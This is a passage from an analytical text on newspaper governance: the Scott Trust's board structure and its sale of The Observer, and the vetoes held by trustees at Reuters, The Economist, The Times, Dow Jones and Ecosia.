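A nominations committee looks for new directors and recommends them to the board. Forgan's statement also mentions a 75% majority for these appointments. With twelve directors, a candidate would need nine votes, which makes it hard for a narrow majority to fill the board with its allies but could let a minority keep out people who would challenge it.

Most directors serve for five years and can have one further term of five. To stay longer, a director needs exceptional circumstances and the votes of 75% of the others. The framework makes different rules for four members:

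- The editor joins automatically and leaves the board on ceasing to be editor.
- One serving Guardian journalist sits on the board for up to five years in total. The staff hold an indicative vote, which the board takes into account but need not follow. The journalist is a full director, owes the same duty of confidentiality as the rest, and does not represent the staff.
- A director appointed as a member of the Scott family can serve for up to 20 years. Russell Scott, who joined in September 2015, could therefore stay until 2035.
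- The chair serves for five years and can have five more, with a limit of 15 years on the board in total.

The board must advertise the post of chair and conduct a professional search. The chair must have substantial experience of journalism, and the framework requires above all "a person of bravery and integrity" who could respond quickly to a major issue facing the editor. These qualities are hard to test in an interview, but the chair may need them to defend an editor against a government or a very rich litigant.

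The journalist's seat is the closest thing to an election in the Scott Trust's structure. It is weaker than the votes at Organically Grown Company because the Trust can reject the winner, and the winner is not allowed to act as the staff's delegate. The framework rules this out because a delegate's loyalty to the staff could conflict with a director's duty to the company. A board considering job cuts would still hear from someone who works in the newsroom.

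### What the board gets to know

The Scott Trust's board meets four to six times a year and also holds an away day. Once a year, the chairs of GMG's board and its committees report on the past twelve months. The editor gives a quarterly update, and the chief executive and the readers' editor, who investigates readers' complaints, report regularly. The board reviews the main financial risks at least once a year and receives an annual assessment of how well GMG's board is working. Ideally, the two boards also hold a joint meeting each year.

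The chairs of the Scott Trust and GMG are normally invited to each other's board meetings, where they have no vote. The framework warns the Scott Trust's chair against becoming too involved in operational matters. Anyone who attends all of GMG's meetings will hear about problems early, but may also start to see them as the managers do.

The Scott Trust's board has become more separate from GMG's managers in recent years. The *Corporate governance* statement for the year to April 2018 lists GMG's chief executive as a full member of the board. By 2022 an interim chief executive was attending by invitation, and the framework keeps that arrangement. The board can now discuss the chief executive's performance without having to exclude one of its own directors.

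The Scott Trust has better access to information than the map publisher's trustees. Every GMG director is free to give it any information about GMG, so a worried director can warn it without breaking a confidence. GMG's board is also expected to warn the Scott Trust's chair early about any problem relevant to the Trust's role.

Much of this information still comes from the people the board supervises, so an editor or chief executive who wanted to hide a problem could leave it out of a report. The other sources make that riskier. The journalist on the board hears what colleagues are saying, an audit committee that serves all three companies reviews the accounts, and the readers' editor sees the complaints.

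### The editor's seat on the board

The editor is a full member of the board that sets her pay and can dismiss her. This arrangement is older than the company. In the *Minutes of Evidence* from a 2007–08 inquiry by the House of Lords Select Committee on Communications, a witness names Rusbridger, then the editor, as a member of the trust. One objection is that directors may find it hard to judge a colleague they meet every few months, and that she may learn of their doubts before they have agreed on what to do.

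The editor-in-chief also has some influence over who judges her. The board consults her before it selects a new chair, and then needs written approval from at least 75% of the directors, "including the EiC". If that phrase means she must be among those who approve, she can veto the choice. The Scott Trust also acts on her advice when it appoints the readers' editor, who investigates complaints about her newspaper.

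The framework includes several safeguards. The board must meet without the editor at least once a year, and its meetings currently include a closed session without her. She is also expected to stay out of some discussions. A retiring editor can become chair only in extraordinary circumstances, so editors do not normally supervise their successors. In the year to April 2022, two of the board's eight meetings were for non-executive directors only, and the editor, Katharine Viner, attended the other six.

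These measures give the other directors time to talk freely, and Viner has only one vote in twelve. Her presence also lets the board question the editor directly, without having to rely on a manager's account of the newsroom. But the three companies' boards can change the framework by agreement, so the closed sessions are less protected than they would be if the articles required them.

The safeguards also do little to limit Viner's influence over the choice of directors. She joined the board in June 2015, and by March 2025 she had served longer than any of the other eleven directors. They have term limits but the editor does not, so an editor who stays long enough will have been on the board when everyone who could vote to dismiss her was appointed.

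## What the Scott Trust has done with its powers

The Scott Trust rarely has to choose an editor for The Guardian, and Katharine Viner is only the fifth since 1944. But it has had to decide several times which businesses to keep. In the 1960s its chair helped stop The Guardian from merging with The Times. The group later sold most of its other companies, and in December 2024 the board approved the sale of The Observer while that paper's journalists were on strike.

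### Choosing editors

A. P. Wadsworth edited the paper from 1944 to 1956, Alastair Hetherington until 1975, Peter Preston until 1995 and Alan Rusbridger until 2015. They served almost 18 years on average. Wadsworth stepped down because of illness, Hetherington left to run BBC Scotland, Preston moved to another senior post in the group, and Rusbridger announced his own departure. None was publicly dismissed, though outsiders might not know if the board had pressed an editor to go.

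These long terms could mean that the trustees chose well and then left their editors alone, as Forgan thought they should. They could also mean that dismissal is too drastic for a board to use except in a disaster. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because the Scott Trust has not had to deal publicly with an editor who abandoned the paper's principles.

In the 2015 contest, the editorial staff of The Guardian and The Observer held an indicative ballot, which guaranteed the winner a place on the shortlist but not the job. Viner, who then ran the American edition, received 438 first-preference votes, or 53%. Emily Bell, a former head of the group's digital journalism, received 188; Janine Gibson, who ran the website, received 175; and Wolfgang Blau, the director of digital strategy, received 29. The board appointed Viner in March. Rejecting a candidate with a clear majority would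 put the new editor in conflict with the staff from the start, so even a non-binding vote gives the staff some influence.

The board had also planned for Rusbridger to become its chair in 2016, but he withdrew that May. The Guardian had expanded quickly in his last years as editor, especially abroad, and its losses grew when advertising income fell. Viner and the chief executive, David Pemsel, were now cutting costs. Rusbridger told staff that Viner and Pemsel wanted to plan the future with a new chair, and that he understood their reasons. As chair, he would have supervised people who were undoing some of his decisions. Alex Graham, a television producer, became chair instead.

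The outcome was probably sensible, but the editor's and chief executive's wishes seem to have counted for more than the board's original plan. A repeat is unlikely under the current framework, which allows a retiring editor to become chair only in extraordinary circumstances.

### The merger with The Times

In 1966 The Guardian was losing money, and Laurence Scott, a grandson of C. P. Scott who chaired the paper's publishing company, tried to merge it with The Times. His cousin Richard Scott, who chaired the trustees and was also the paper's Washington correspondent, supported the editor, Hetherington, in opposing the merger. The talks failed, and Roy Thomson, the Canadian owner of The Sunday Times, bought The Times instead.

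Laurence Scott, the head of the business, favoured a merger, but the head of the trust could refuse it. Ordinary shareholders might well have preferred a merger to continued losses. The trustees had no large investment fund to fall back on, so the Guardian survived on cost cuts and the profits of its sister paper, the Manchester Evening News.

### Paying for the losses

For decades the group used profitable businesses to support The Guardian. The most valuable was Auto Trader, which began as a magazine of used-car advertisements and became a website. In 2007 the group sold almost half of it to Apax, a private equity firm, valuing the whole business at about £1.35 billion. In 2014 it sold Apax the remaining 50.1% for £619 million.

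In 2010 the group also sold its regional newspapers, including the Manchester Evening News, to the publisher Trinity Mirror for £44.8 million. Only £7.4 million of that was cash, and the rest was the value of being released from a printing contract. The Manchester Evening News had kept The Guardian in business in the 1960s, but the group no longer needed it. The trustees' purpose was to protect The Guardian, so they had no duty to keep the Manchester paper.

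The group soon needed the Auto Trader money, because it made an operating loss of almost £70 million in the year to April 2016. Its managers announced plans to cut costs by 20% and shed 250 jobs in Britain, and three years later the group made a small operating profit. The endowment gave the managers time to make the cuts and to persuade readers to pay for a website they could read for free.

Readers' payments now matter much more than they did then. Viner told a newspaper conference that digital reader revenue had risen from nothing to £125 million a year in a decade (Tobitt, 2026, *Viner says Guardian has seen decade of booming foreign and reader revenue*). The figures below for the first two years come from the Scott Trust's accounts, and those for 2026 come from Press Gazette's *Guardian grows revenue to record £282m boosted by US operation*.

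| Year to March | Revenue | Digital reader revenue | Cash shortfall | Endowment at year end | Shortfall as a share of endowment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | £257.8m | £88.2m | £36.5m | £1,274.9m | 2.9% |
| 2025 | £275.9m | £107.3m | £24.3m | £1,246.3m | 1.9% |
| 2026 | £282m | £126m | £17m | £1.35bn | 1.3% |

The shortfall has more than halved in two years, but the group defines this measure itself, counting the cash items that managers consider most important. The operating business's adjusted loss, which is closer to an ordinary measure of profit, fell much less between 2024 and 2025, from £33.9 million to £32.7 million. The group aims only for revenue to cover running costs, not what it calls strategic investments, such as new apps. Ole Jacob Sunde, the Scott Trust's chair, called the 2025 shortfall substantial in comments quoted in MediaPost's *'The Guardian' Reports Worldwide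 Revenue Hike*, but attributed much of it to deliberate investment in journalism and technology.

The endowment has its own risks. It shrank by £28.6 million in the year to March 2025, slightly more than The Guardian's shortfall, then grew by about £100 million the next year. In March 2025 about 39% of it was in investments without a quoted market price, so its stated value depends partly on fund managers' estimates.

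The Scott Trust also spends money on its subsidiary purpose of promoting liberal journalism. It is the main funder of the Guardian Foundation, a charity that teaches young people about the news and trains journalists abroad. The group gave the foundation about £1.1 million in cash and services in the year to March 2025. The trust also funds a programme in response to research on the links between The Guardian's founders and slavery. The programme has paid for academic research, and the paper has appointed eight correspondents to cover Black communities around the world.

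### The sale of The Observer

At the start of 2024, Tortoise Media, a digital news company founded by the former Times editor James Harding, approached the group about buying The Observer. The managers told staff about the approach in September. By then The Observer was a Sunday print newspaper with about 70 journalists, and The Guardian's website was the only place their work appeared online.

The main terms, as Tobitt, in *Tortoise-Observer deal signed and Lucy Rock named print editor*, and the Scott Trust's accounts describe them, were these:

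- Tortoise paid for the paper in cash and shares. It did not disclose how much cash.
- The Scott Trust invested £5 million in Tortoise, and its total holding came to 9%.
- Tortoise promised to invest £25 million in The Observer over five years, including the Scott Trust's £5 million.
- Tortoise agreed to pay the group for printing, distribution and marketing services for five years.
- The Scott Trust received one seat on Tortoise's main board and one on its editorial board.

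The journalists objected almost at once. The joint Guardian and Observer branch of the National Union of Journalists passed a motion of no confidence in the Scott Trust's board. In an indicative vote in October, 93% of voters were willing to strike, on a turnout of 70% (Ponsford, 2024, *Guardian Media Group journalists back strike in indicative vote*). The journalists went on strike for 48 hours from 4 December and again from 12 December.

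The Scott Trust's board met on the evening of 5 December, near the end of the first strike, and approved the sale in principle. Ponsford's *Scott Trust approves sale of The Observer to Tortoise Media* reproduces the email Sunde sent to staff the next morning. The email listed what the board had asked for: a continuing stake for the Scott Trust, secure funding, patient investors who shared its values, and a well-run board on which it had a role. The sale closed on 22 April 2025.

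### Did the Scott Trust break its duty?

In a letter quoted by Michigan Public (2024), former editors of The Observer wrote to the board about its "duty of stewardship". They thanked the Scott Trust for 30 years of support but said they saw no crisis that could justify a rushed sale. *Scott Trust and Guardian management face staff fury over Observer sale* (Ponsford, 2024) describes a meeting on 6 December at which journalists accused the leaders of betraying the Scott Trust's values by dealing with a single bidder. Many also feared that a paywall would leave them with a smaller, wealthier readership.

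This is a weak legal argument because the purpose clause does not protect The Observer. The board could reasonably argue that selling the paper would let The Guardian's managers concentrate on growing abroad and online, and that a new owner with £25 million to spend would do more for liberal journalism than one with other priorities.

The moral argument is better. The Observer contributed £3 million to the group in the year to August 2024, before deducting its share of common costs such as offices and technology. The managers said it made a loss after those costs, but some of those costs would remain once the paper had gone. The Scott Trust chose not to keep The Observer, though it could have afforded to with an endowment worth more than £1.2 billion.

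According to the accounts, new investment would give The Observer a "long overdue digital presence". The Scott Trust had controlled the paper throughout the time that this became overdue. Viner told the meeting that she had worried for some time about a print-only paper published weekly and only in Britain. Her audience shouted back that their work went around the world as Guardian journalism. Their objection was reasonable, since the group had put The Observer's articles on The Guardian's website, which was largely why the paper had no site of its own.

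On the sale process, the managers answered that they had looked for other possible investors at the start and had received no credible rival bid. Lawyers had passed on two anonymous approaches without substantive details. Dale Vince, a green-energy entrepreneur, had said he was interested only if the deal with Tortoise ran into trouble. This is a fair reply to the charge that the board ignored a better offer, but a weaker one to the staff's request for a pause so that other bidders could come forward, because serious buyers seldom prepare a full offer for a newspaper whose owner is negotiating with someone else.

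Alex DeGroote, a media analyst, told Tobitt that the Scott Trust had paid an inflated price for its shares. A £5 million investment for 9% implies that the combined company was worth about £55 million, while DeGroote said he would value Tortoise at £6 million and The Observer at about £16 million. His figures total only £22 million, but they seem to leave out the £25 million of new investment, which would bring the total to about £47 million. The Scott Trust also received some of its 9% as payment for The Observer, so nobody can work out the true price without knowing how many shares the £5 million bought. Tobitt understood that the group would eventually get back more than £5 million from the deal as a whole.

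### Who the staff could appeal to

Sunde, Viner, the chair of GMG and its chief executive all signed the email that announced the board's approval. In principle the Scott Trust stands above the managers and can refuse what they propose, but in this dispute the owner, the editor and the managers were on one side and the journalists on the other. Michelle Stanistreet, then the union's general secretary, accused GMG of bad faith. According to The Independent's *Journalists to strike over planned sale of Observer newspaper*, she said its negotiators had revealed, hours into a meeting, that a recommendation to sell had already been agreed.

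The vote of no confidence had no legal effect. Five of the Scott Trust's directors hold all its shares, as a formality, and pass them on when they leave the board, so the journalists had no outside shareholder to lobby. They could apply real pressure only through strikes and bad publicity, and neither stopped the sale.

One member of the board, Haroon Siddique, was The Guardian's legal affairs correspondent. He had joined in 2022 after hustings and a staff ballot. In Press Gazette's *Scott Trust appoints new journalist director to board* (2022), he said he was honoured to be "representing" his colleagues. Under the framework the board approved two years later, the journalist director does not represent the staff. He may have argued forcefully for them in private, but his duty of confidentiality would have prevented him from telling them so.

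At the meeting on 6 December, a well-known journalist asked whether Sunde knew his name. Sunde admitted that he didn't. The journalist, who had worked there for 34 years, replied that the person overseeing the papers ought to know the people who wrote them. Sunde said he had spent much of his life promoting liberal journalism and cared about it deeply. A chair who keeps out of daily operations, as expected under the framework, will inevitably be a stranger to much of the newsroom. That distance helps protect journalists from interference, but it also makes it harder for them to trust the chair when he sells their newspaper.

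Jonathan Paine joined the board on 31 October 2024, five weeks before it voted on the sale. Press Gazette asked about the recruitment of an extra member at that time and was told that the company advertises such posts and follows an open and rigorous process. The framework probably required nine of the twelve directors to approve the sale, so one new member could have mattered, but Sunde's email gave no figures for the vote.

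After the deal was signed, the union branch demanded "fundamental reforms to governance", according to London Freelance Branch's *New statement from Guardian and Observer NUJ branch*. The board continued to choose its own members. In August 2025 it appointed Jane Martinson, a professor of financial journalism and former head of media at The Guardian, without a staff election.

### The Observer under its new owner

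Press Gazette reported at the end of 2025 that at least a third of The Observer's roughly 70 journalists had taken redundancy pay or found other posts at The Guardian instead of following the paper to Tortoise, and that nobody from the sport, business or international desks had moved.

The new owner has kept the print edition, which was believed to sell about 100,000 copies a week at the time of the relaunch. It also built a separate website and introduced a digital subscription in November 2025. An investigation into the truthfulness of *The Salt Path*, a best-selling memoir, attracted the most readers, according to The Audiencers' *Inside The Observer's first digital subscription*. Richard Furness, one of the paper's chief executives, said that its audience and market share were growing. Tortoise set a target of 100,000 digital subscribers during the sale, and progress towards it would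 be better evidence of growth than his statement.

The Scott Trust has much less power over The Observer than when it owned the whole paper. With a 9% stake, it cannot appoint the editor or stop another sale by itself, unless the shareholders' agreement gives it special rights. Tortoise promised to honour the Scott Trust's values in its editorial code. The Trust's representatives on both boards can complain if Tortoise breaks that promise, but they are in the minority. If Tortoise runs short of money, its larger investors will decide what happens to the paper.

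The Guardian's group lost about £18 million of yearly print revenue when it sold The Observer, but its total revenue rose by £6 million, so revenue from the rest of the business must have grown by roughly £24 million. Its editorial staff fell from 913 to 865, partly because of the sale. Judged by the Scott Trust's core purpose, the decision to sell looks sound so far.

### The trust or the endowment

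The Guardian's ownership structure means that no proprietor can order the editor to please a politician or an advertiser. Guardian Media Group's *Annual Report* (2025) goes further and states that this structure leaves the company "entirely free from political and commercial influence". That is too strong for a business that sells advertising and licenses its journalism to AI companies.

A sceptic could reply that the money matters more than the structure. Many newspapers could be brave with a £1.35 billion endowment. Without it, the losses of 2015–16 would have forced much deeper cuts or a rescue by a rich owner, and the Scott Trust's right to appoint the editor would have meant little at a newspaper that could not pay its reporters. The group was also lucky to own a car-advertising business that became extremely valuable, which had little to do with the trustees' wisdom about journalism.

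But the endowment exists partly because of the trust. Auto Trader was a lucky investment, and ordinary shareholders would probably have wanted much of the £619 million from it paid out to them. The Scott Trust's constitution forbids dividends, so the money stayed in the group as a permanent reserve for the Guardian.

Timing also helps to separate the two causes. The merger with The Times failed decades before the endowment existed, and the trustees' refusal to support it was an important reason. In 2015–16 the ownership had not changed, but the losses were far larger and the endowment's money was essential. The Observer, which the purpose clause left out, was sold even though it had the same owner and endowment behind it as The Guardian.

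The structure may also bring in money from readers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that GMG's chief executive, Anna Bateson, attributed the unusual level of donations from Americans partly to The Guardian's nonprofit structure, along with its global outlook and free website. (The publisher is legally an ordinary company.) Reader donations make up about 71% of The Guardian's revenue in the United States. People are probably more willing to give to a newspaper when they know that no shareholder will profit. If so, the trust helps fund the independence it protects, though nobody has measured how much readers would give to the same paper under a different owner.

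The sceptic's argument has become weaker as the shortfall has fallen. A gap of £17 million is about 6% of the group's revenue, and managers could close it with painful but ordinary cuts if the endowment disappeared. The Scott Trust now has the easier problem of deciding how much of the money to use. If it spent 3% of the endowment each year, it would have about £40 million, more than twice what The Guardian needed in the year to March 2026. It could hire more reporters, or keep the money for a crisis as bad as the last one. The directors will not gain personally either way, but they have no shareholder or regulator to tell them they are being too cautious.

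## Vetoes over editors and sales

The Scott Trust chooses The Guardian's editor, and 75% of its directors must agree before anyone can sell the paper. The bodies that protect several other publishers can only refuse an editor, an owner or a sale that someone else proposes.

A veto is useful only if the company has to ask for consent before it acts, and if a decision taken without that consent has no effect. Suppose the map publisher's trustees hold no board seats, but can veto a merger or the dismissal of the chief cartographer. If the board signs a merger agreement without asking them, they can go to court, probably before the merger closes, because it also needs a shareholder vote and a filing with the state. But a director who wants to get rid of the cartographer can tell her privately that she has no future at the company. If she resigns, there is no dismissal for the trustees to veto.

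### The Founders Share at Reuters

Reuters is an international news agency that sells its reports to newspapers, broadcasters and financial firms. In 1941, when wartime censorship and propaganda were a serious threat, its British owners wanted to sell half of the shares to newspaper proprietors. To protect the agency's reputation, the shareholders signed an agreement that committed it to integrity, independence and freedom from bias, and agreed that no single interest should dominate it. The Reuters Founders Share Company now protects these principles, and a booklet about the company recounts this history (Thomson Reuters, 2018).

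The agreement bound a small group of newspaper owners, but in 1984 they decided to list Reuters on the stock market, where anyone could buy shares. They therefore set up the Founders Share Company to hold one special share. Its directors, known as trustees, could veto certain changes to Reuters' constitution and limit every shareholder to a 15% stake. Anyone who exceeded the limit would lose all their votes until Reuters' board had sold the excess.

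The trustees did not have to prove that a buyer meant harm, because the limit depended only on the size of the holding. The buyer also had little to gain by ignoring them. The company's own booklet credits the trustees' "absolute refusal" to relax the limit with defeating several attacks on Reuters' independence, but it does not name the attackers.

The present version of the Founders Share takes effect when anyone the trustees have not approved holds 15% or more, or when a buyer tries to take control by acquiring 30% or more. The share then carries enough votes, together with those of approved shareholders, to cancel out the buyer's votes or to decide any shareholder resolution. If an unapproved investor used 200 votes out of 1,000 to elect a new board, the trustees could in effect cast 200 against.

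### An exception for the Thomson family

In 2007 Thomson, a Canadian information company, proposed to buy Reuters. Woodbridge, the Thomson family's investment company, controlled Thomson and would have a majority of the votes in the combined company, far above the 15% limit. The first of Reuters' principles forbids the agency to pass into the hands of "any one interest, group or faction", so the trustees had an obvious reason to refuse.

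They agreed, partly because they thought the deal would help to secure Reuters' finances. They also obtained three promises from Woodbridge:

- It would support the principles and use its votes to give effect to them.
- It would not transfer shares to anyone who had not agreed to support the principles, unless the trustees consented.
- If its holding fell to 35% or below, the trustees' previous rights would revive.

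The sale closed in April 2008. *Thomson family raises its stake* (2008), published by The Baron, a website for former Reuters staff, put the family's voting interest at about 54% the following month. In a more recent Thomson Reuters shareholder filing, Woodbridge and related holders have 70.56% of the shares.

The trustees cannot withdraw their approval of Woodbridge while the Thomson family controls it. They still examine how Woodbridge intends to vote on each shareholder resolution, and can require it to vote consistently with the principles. But they exchanged a 15% limit on its holding for a promise about its conduct, which is harder to enforce. A court can tell much more easily whether a holding exceeds the limit than whether a vote for a cheaper news service is consistent with "integrity".

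The decision is hard to reconcile with the wording of the first principle. The trustees' best defence is that an agency short of money may not stay independent for long, and that the Thomson family had a good reputation for leaving its newspapers alone. Nobody bypassed the veto in 2008, since the trustees were asked and gave their approval.

The power survived two later reorganisations. The merged group at first had a British and a Canadian parent company, with a Founders Share in each. In 2009 it planned to leave the London stock market and cancel the British share, which worried Michael Reupke, a former editor-in-chief. David Schlesinger, the editor-in-chief at the time, replied that the trustees would carry on, according to The Baron's *Reuters trustees to continue after de-listing* (2009). The trustees kept the Founders Share in the Canadian company.

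In 2018 Thomson Reuters sold 55% of its financial data business, which had been a major customer of its Reuters news agency, to funds managed by the private equity firm Blackstone. The trustees supported the sale and gained a more specific veto. Thomson Reuters must now get their consent before selling the news agency or making any material acquisition or disposal that involves it. The trustees must also approve certain changes to a 30-year contract under which the data business pays for Reuters news. These powers let them block a sale of the agency and protect a large part of its income, though they can no longer prevent one family from controlling the parent company.

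They have much less power over the editor. Thomson Reuters must let them consult its board before it appoints or removes the editor-in-chief, but it doesn't need their agreement. It must also keep them informed of material matters that affect the principles. There are between 14 and 18 trustees. According to Thomson Reuters' *The Trustees*, they meet at least twice a year. A group of that size could study a proposed sale carefully, but would probably be slow to help an editor whose owner wanted to remove her within days.

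### The Economist's trustees

The Economist, a British weekly, has four trustees, who choose their own successors. They have no votes as shareholders and receive no dividends. The Economist Group's *Annual report and accounts 2021* (2021) lists four matters that need their approval:

- the appointment of the editor-in-chief, whom the board proposes;
- the appointment of the board's chair;
- transfers of the "A" and "B" special shares, which carry the right to appoint directors;
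- changes to fundamental provisions of the company's articles.

The trustees have no other rights. They can only accept or reject the board's candidate for editor, although The Economist's website, as quoted by Press Gazette, describes the editor as "appointed by trustees". Their listed rights cover appointing an editor but not dismissing one, so they apparently could not stop the board from dismissing an editor, though they could reject its choice of successor.

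They also have no say over the chief executive, whom the board alone appoints. Press Gazette's *Economist president Luke Bradley-Jones to become group CEO* reported that Bradley-Jones would succeed Lara Boro on 1 August 2026.

The trustees' power over share transfers became important in 2015, when the publisher Pearson sold its half of the company. According to InPublishing's *Economist Group buys back shares from Pearson*, The Economist bought back 20% of the shares for £182 million, funded partly by the sale of its London headquarters. Exor, the investment company of Italy's Agnelli family, bought the other 30% for £287 million.

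The deal, which the trustees supported, came with new rules that nobody may own more than half of the shares or cast more than 20% of the votes. Exor now owns 43.4% of the company, so the voting cap leaves it with less than half the votes its shares would otherwise carry. Its special shares let it appoint six of up to thirteen directors, and the individuals who hold the other class of special shares can appoint seven.

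Ownership changed again in 2026. According to a source in *Storied, faceless, and stubbornly profitable* (Tani, 2026), Lynn Forester de Rothschild wanted to sell her family's stake after failing to persuade the company to aim for higher profit margins and larger dividends. The family missed its own January deadline for a sale. Some people wondered whether the price was too high, or whether the trustees could agree on a suitable buyer.

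In March Stephen Smith, a Canadian financier, agreed to buy the stake, subject to approval by the trustees and the board (The Irish Times, *Canadian billionaire Stephen Smith buys 27% stake in The Economist*, 2026). He completed the purchase of the 26.9% stake on 23 April (The Economist Group, *Stephen Smith and Smith Financial Corporation acquire minority stake in The Economist*, 2026), so the trustees must have consented.

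Smith and Exor together own about 70% of The Economist. If they vote independently, they can cast at most 40% of the votes between them. If they act in concert, the cap applies to them as a group, and they can cast only 20%.

### The national directors of The Times

In 1981 the Thomson family's company sold The Times and The Sunday Times to Rupert Murdoch, who already owned The Sun and the News of the World. The British government consented on the condition that Murdoch keep the two titles separate and let each editor control the paper's journalists and political opinions. He also needed the approval of a majority of the independent national directors, who were outsiders on the newspapers' board, to appoint or dismiss either editor.

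Murdoch made Harold Evans editor of The Times that year, and in March 1982 asked him to resign. Under the conditions, Evans could have refused and forced the directors to vote. He held out for about a week, then resigned. He later argued that the promises of independence had been worthless, while Murdoch blamed a revolt among the paper's staff. The directors never had to decide the dispute, because nobody formally proposed to dismiss Evans.

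An editor in that position had good reason to leave. A vote in his favour would have kept him in his job, but Murdoch would still have controlled his budget and employed all his colleagues, and few editors could run a newspaper for long on those terms.

The directors had more influence 30 years later. James Harding, who later founded Tortoise and bought The Observer, resigned from The Times in December 2012, telling his staff that the owner had made clear it wanted a new editor. Again there was no dismissal to veto, but the owner still needed the directors' approval to replace him with John Witherow, then editor of The Sunday Times. They withheld it because they were concerned that the changes might lead to a merger of the two papers. Witherow had to start as acting editor in January 2013, and the directors did not confirm him until September.

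The delay gave the directors about eight months to seek assurances that the papers would stay separate. Harding didn't return, and Witherow ran The Times throughout, so from the first week the owner had the editor it wanted.

The minister later concluded in the UK government's *Notice of Acceptance* (2019) that the 1981 conditions "lacked clarity and certainty over roles and responsibilities". New undertakings replaced them. Under the stricter system of supervision set out in the UK government's *Written statement to Parliament* (2019), the minister and the competition regulator would monitor the company, and the national directors would report to them every year.

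That system lasted less than three years. In February 2021 the owner, by then called News UK, applied for complete release from the undertakings, citing the decline of printed newspapers among its reasons. Both editors protected by the undertakings supported the application because News UK planned to guarantee their independence in their contracts, Press Gazette reported. The national directors, whom the undertakings also protected, supported it too, according to the UK government's *Invitation to Comment*. Nobody objected after the minister announced that she was inclined to agree, and the UK government's *Notice of release from undertakings* (2022) ended the arrangement in February 2022.

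News UK no longer had to have six independent directors. Press Gazette reported that the company proposed a committee of at least three people to monitor and mediate disputes about independence. A mediator can't block an appointment, and an editor who wants to enforce a promise in her contract has to sue her employer.

The government could abolish the directors' veto because the government had created it. The trustees of The Economist are safer because the articles that protect them can't be fundamentally changed without their agreement.

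### The Dow Jones committee

Murdoch made a similar promise when he bought Dow Jones, the publisher of The Wall Street Journal, in 2007. The Bancroft family, which controlled the company, feared he would interfere with the paper. His company, News Corporation, agreed that it would need the approval of a special committee of five outsiders to appoint or remove the Journal's managing editor and two other senior editors.

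The purchase closed in December 2007, and the managing editor, Marcus Brauchli, resigned the following April. He told colleagues that the new owners should choose their own editor. The committee complained that it had learned of his departure only after it was settled. By then it could do little, because Brauchli had agreed to go and it could not make him stay. In May the committee approved News Corporation's choice of successor, Robert Thomson, a former editor of The Times who was already the Journal's publisher.

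The committee had the right to refuse a dismissal, but it needed to hear about the pressure on Brauchli while he was still deciding what to do. Only Brauchli or his employer could have told it. The employer had no reason to, and an editor negotiating his departure may not want a public fight.

Better drafting could close part of this gap. An agreement could treat any request for an editor's resignation as a dismissal, and require the owner to notify the committee before making the request. It could also delay a resignation for a month so the committee could interview the editor in private. Neither rule would help an editor who had decided the job was no longer worth having, but both would make it harder for an owner to arrange a quick and quiet departure.

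### The Purpose Foundation's veto at Ecosia

The Purpose Foundation uses the veto more narrowly. It holds veto shares in companies that adopt steward-ownership, but plays no part in choosing their managers.

One of these companies is Ecosia, a Berlin search engine that earns money from advertising and spends its profits on planting trees and other climate projects. In 2018 its founder, Christian Kroll, and co-owner, Tim Schumacher, gave up their right to take profits out of the company or sell it for their own gain. They transferred a share with 1% of the votes to the foundation so that neither they nor their successors could reverse the decision.

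A 1% vote would normally block nothing, because shareholders with three-quarters of the votes can change the articles of a German limited company. The foundation's power comes from the articles themselves, which require its consent to certain changes. It can block:

- a sale of the company;
- a change that would let shareholders take out the profits;
- a change that would let people outside the company hold the voting shares;
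- the removal of its own veto.

Ecosia's managers and voting shareholders decide everything else. They choose the chief executive, set salaries, sign contracts with the companies that supply search results, and pick which forests to pay for. If the managers spent the tree-planting budget badly, the foundation could complain but could not use its veto to stop them.

Ecosia's owners would find it hard to bypass the foundation on the matters it does control. In Germany, a notary must record any transfer of shares in a limited company and any change to its articles, and a change to the articles takes effect only when it is entered in the public commercial register. An independent notary would therefore see the documents before the owners could complete a forbidden sale, and could ask for the foundation's consent.

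But owners can take money out of a company without selling it or changing its articles. They could pay themselves very high salaries, or have Ecosia rent its offices from a relative at twice the market price. Neither requires the veto holder's consent, so the veto holder would have to find out some other way, such as through the regular audits that Germany's ministries want for companies with locked assets.

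The foundation also has less freedom than the Reuters trustees had in 2008. Its task is to refuse any sale that would end steward-ownership, so a bidder has little to gain by offering it assurances. This makes the protection more reliable but less flexible. If Ecosia ran out of money and only an ordinary commercial buyer would rescue it, the foundation might have to choose between breaking its promise and letting the company fail.

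### When pressure replaces a formal decision

A sale, a share transfer or new articles take legal effect only once certain people sign or register them, so a veto holder has a definite moment to refuse. But an owner can press an editor to resign without signing anything. Evans, Harding and Brauchli all left while other people held, but never used, a veto over their dismissal.

The Economist is the best evidence that a veto can also restrain informal pressure. Media companies including the German publisher Axel Springer looked at the Rothschild stake, but Tani found that they came to believe the sellers and the paper wanted a passive buyer who would please the trustees and not meddle much in its journalism. If that is right, a publisher that wanted to run The Economist had reason not to bid, and the trustees influenced the behaviour of future owners without refusing anyone.

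The trustees deserve only part of the credit. A buyer can never cast more than 20% of the votes, so he has little chance of running the company even with the trustees' approval. The Economist is also profitable, with an operating profit of £48.1 million on revenue of £368.5 million in 2025, so its owners have had less reason to demand changes than the owners of a loss-making paper.

The timing of the veto probably explains more. The Economist's trustees can reject a prospective owner who seems likely to interfere with the editor. At The Times and the Journal, Murdoch was already the owner when the directors and the committee took up their duties, so they had to restrain him one decision at a time. The Reuters trustees did examine the Thomson family in advance, but their approval is irrevocable, so they must now rely on the family's promises as well.

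Even The Economist's trustees depend on others to bring them a decision. The paper's editors customarily serve about ten years, and Zanny Minton Beddoes, appointed in 2015, had planned to give the trustees a list of strong candidates to succeed her. After the Rothschild sale became public in October 2025, the board asked her to stay for two more years. Foreign editor Patrick Foulis, whom many colleagues expected to succeed her, then left. The trustees' listed powers cover appointing an editor but do not mention extending an editor's term, so the board may not have needed their consent to postpone the choice.

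## Trusts and foundations that elect the boards of large companies

The Economist's trustees can reject a candidate for editor, but only after the board has proposed one. The trusts and foundations that control Bosch, Patagonia, Novo Nordisk, Tata and Hershey can put directors on the board themselves. In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced most of the drug company's board in 24 days. The Tata and Hershey trusts have had serious trouble with their own trustees, and in both cases a public official stepped in.

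### Bosch and Patagonia

Bosch, the German engineering group, separates votes from profits almost completely. According to Bosch (2026), a charity called Robert Bosch Stiftung holds about 94% of the share capital but has no influence on the group's strategy. A partnership, Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, holds 0.01% of the capital and about 93% of the votes. If Bosch paid out €100 million in dividends, the charity would receive roughly €95 million and the partnership about €10,000. (Bosch owns about 1% of its own shares, which earn nothing.)

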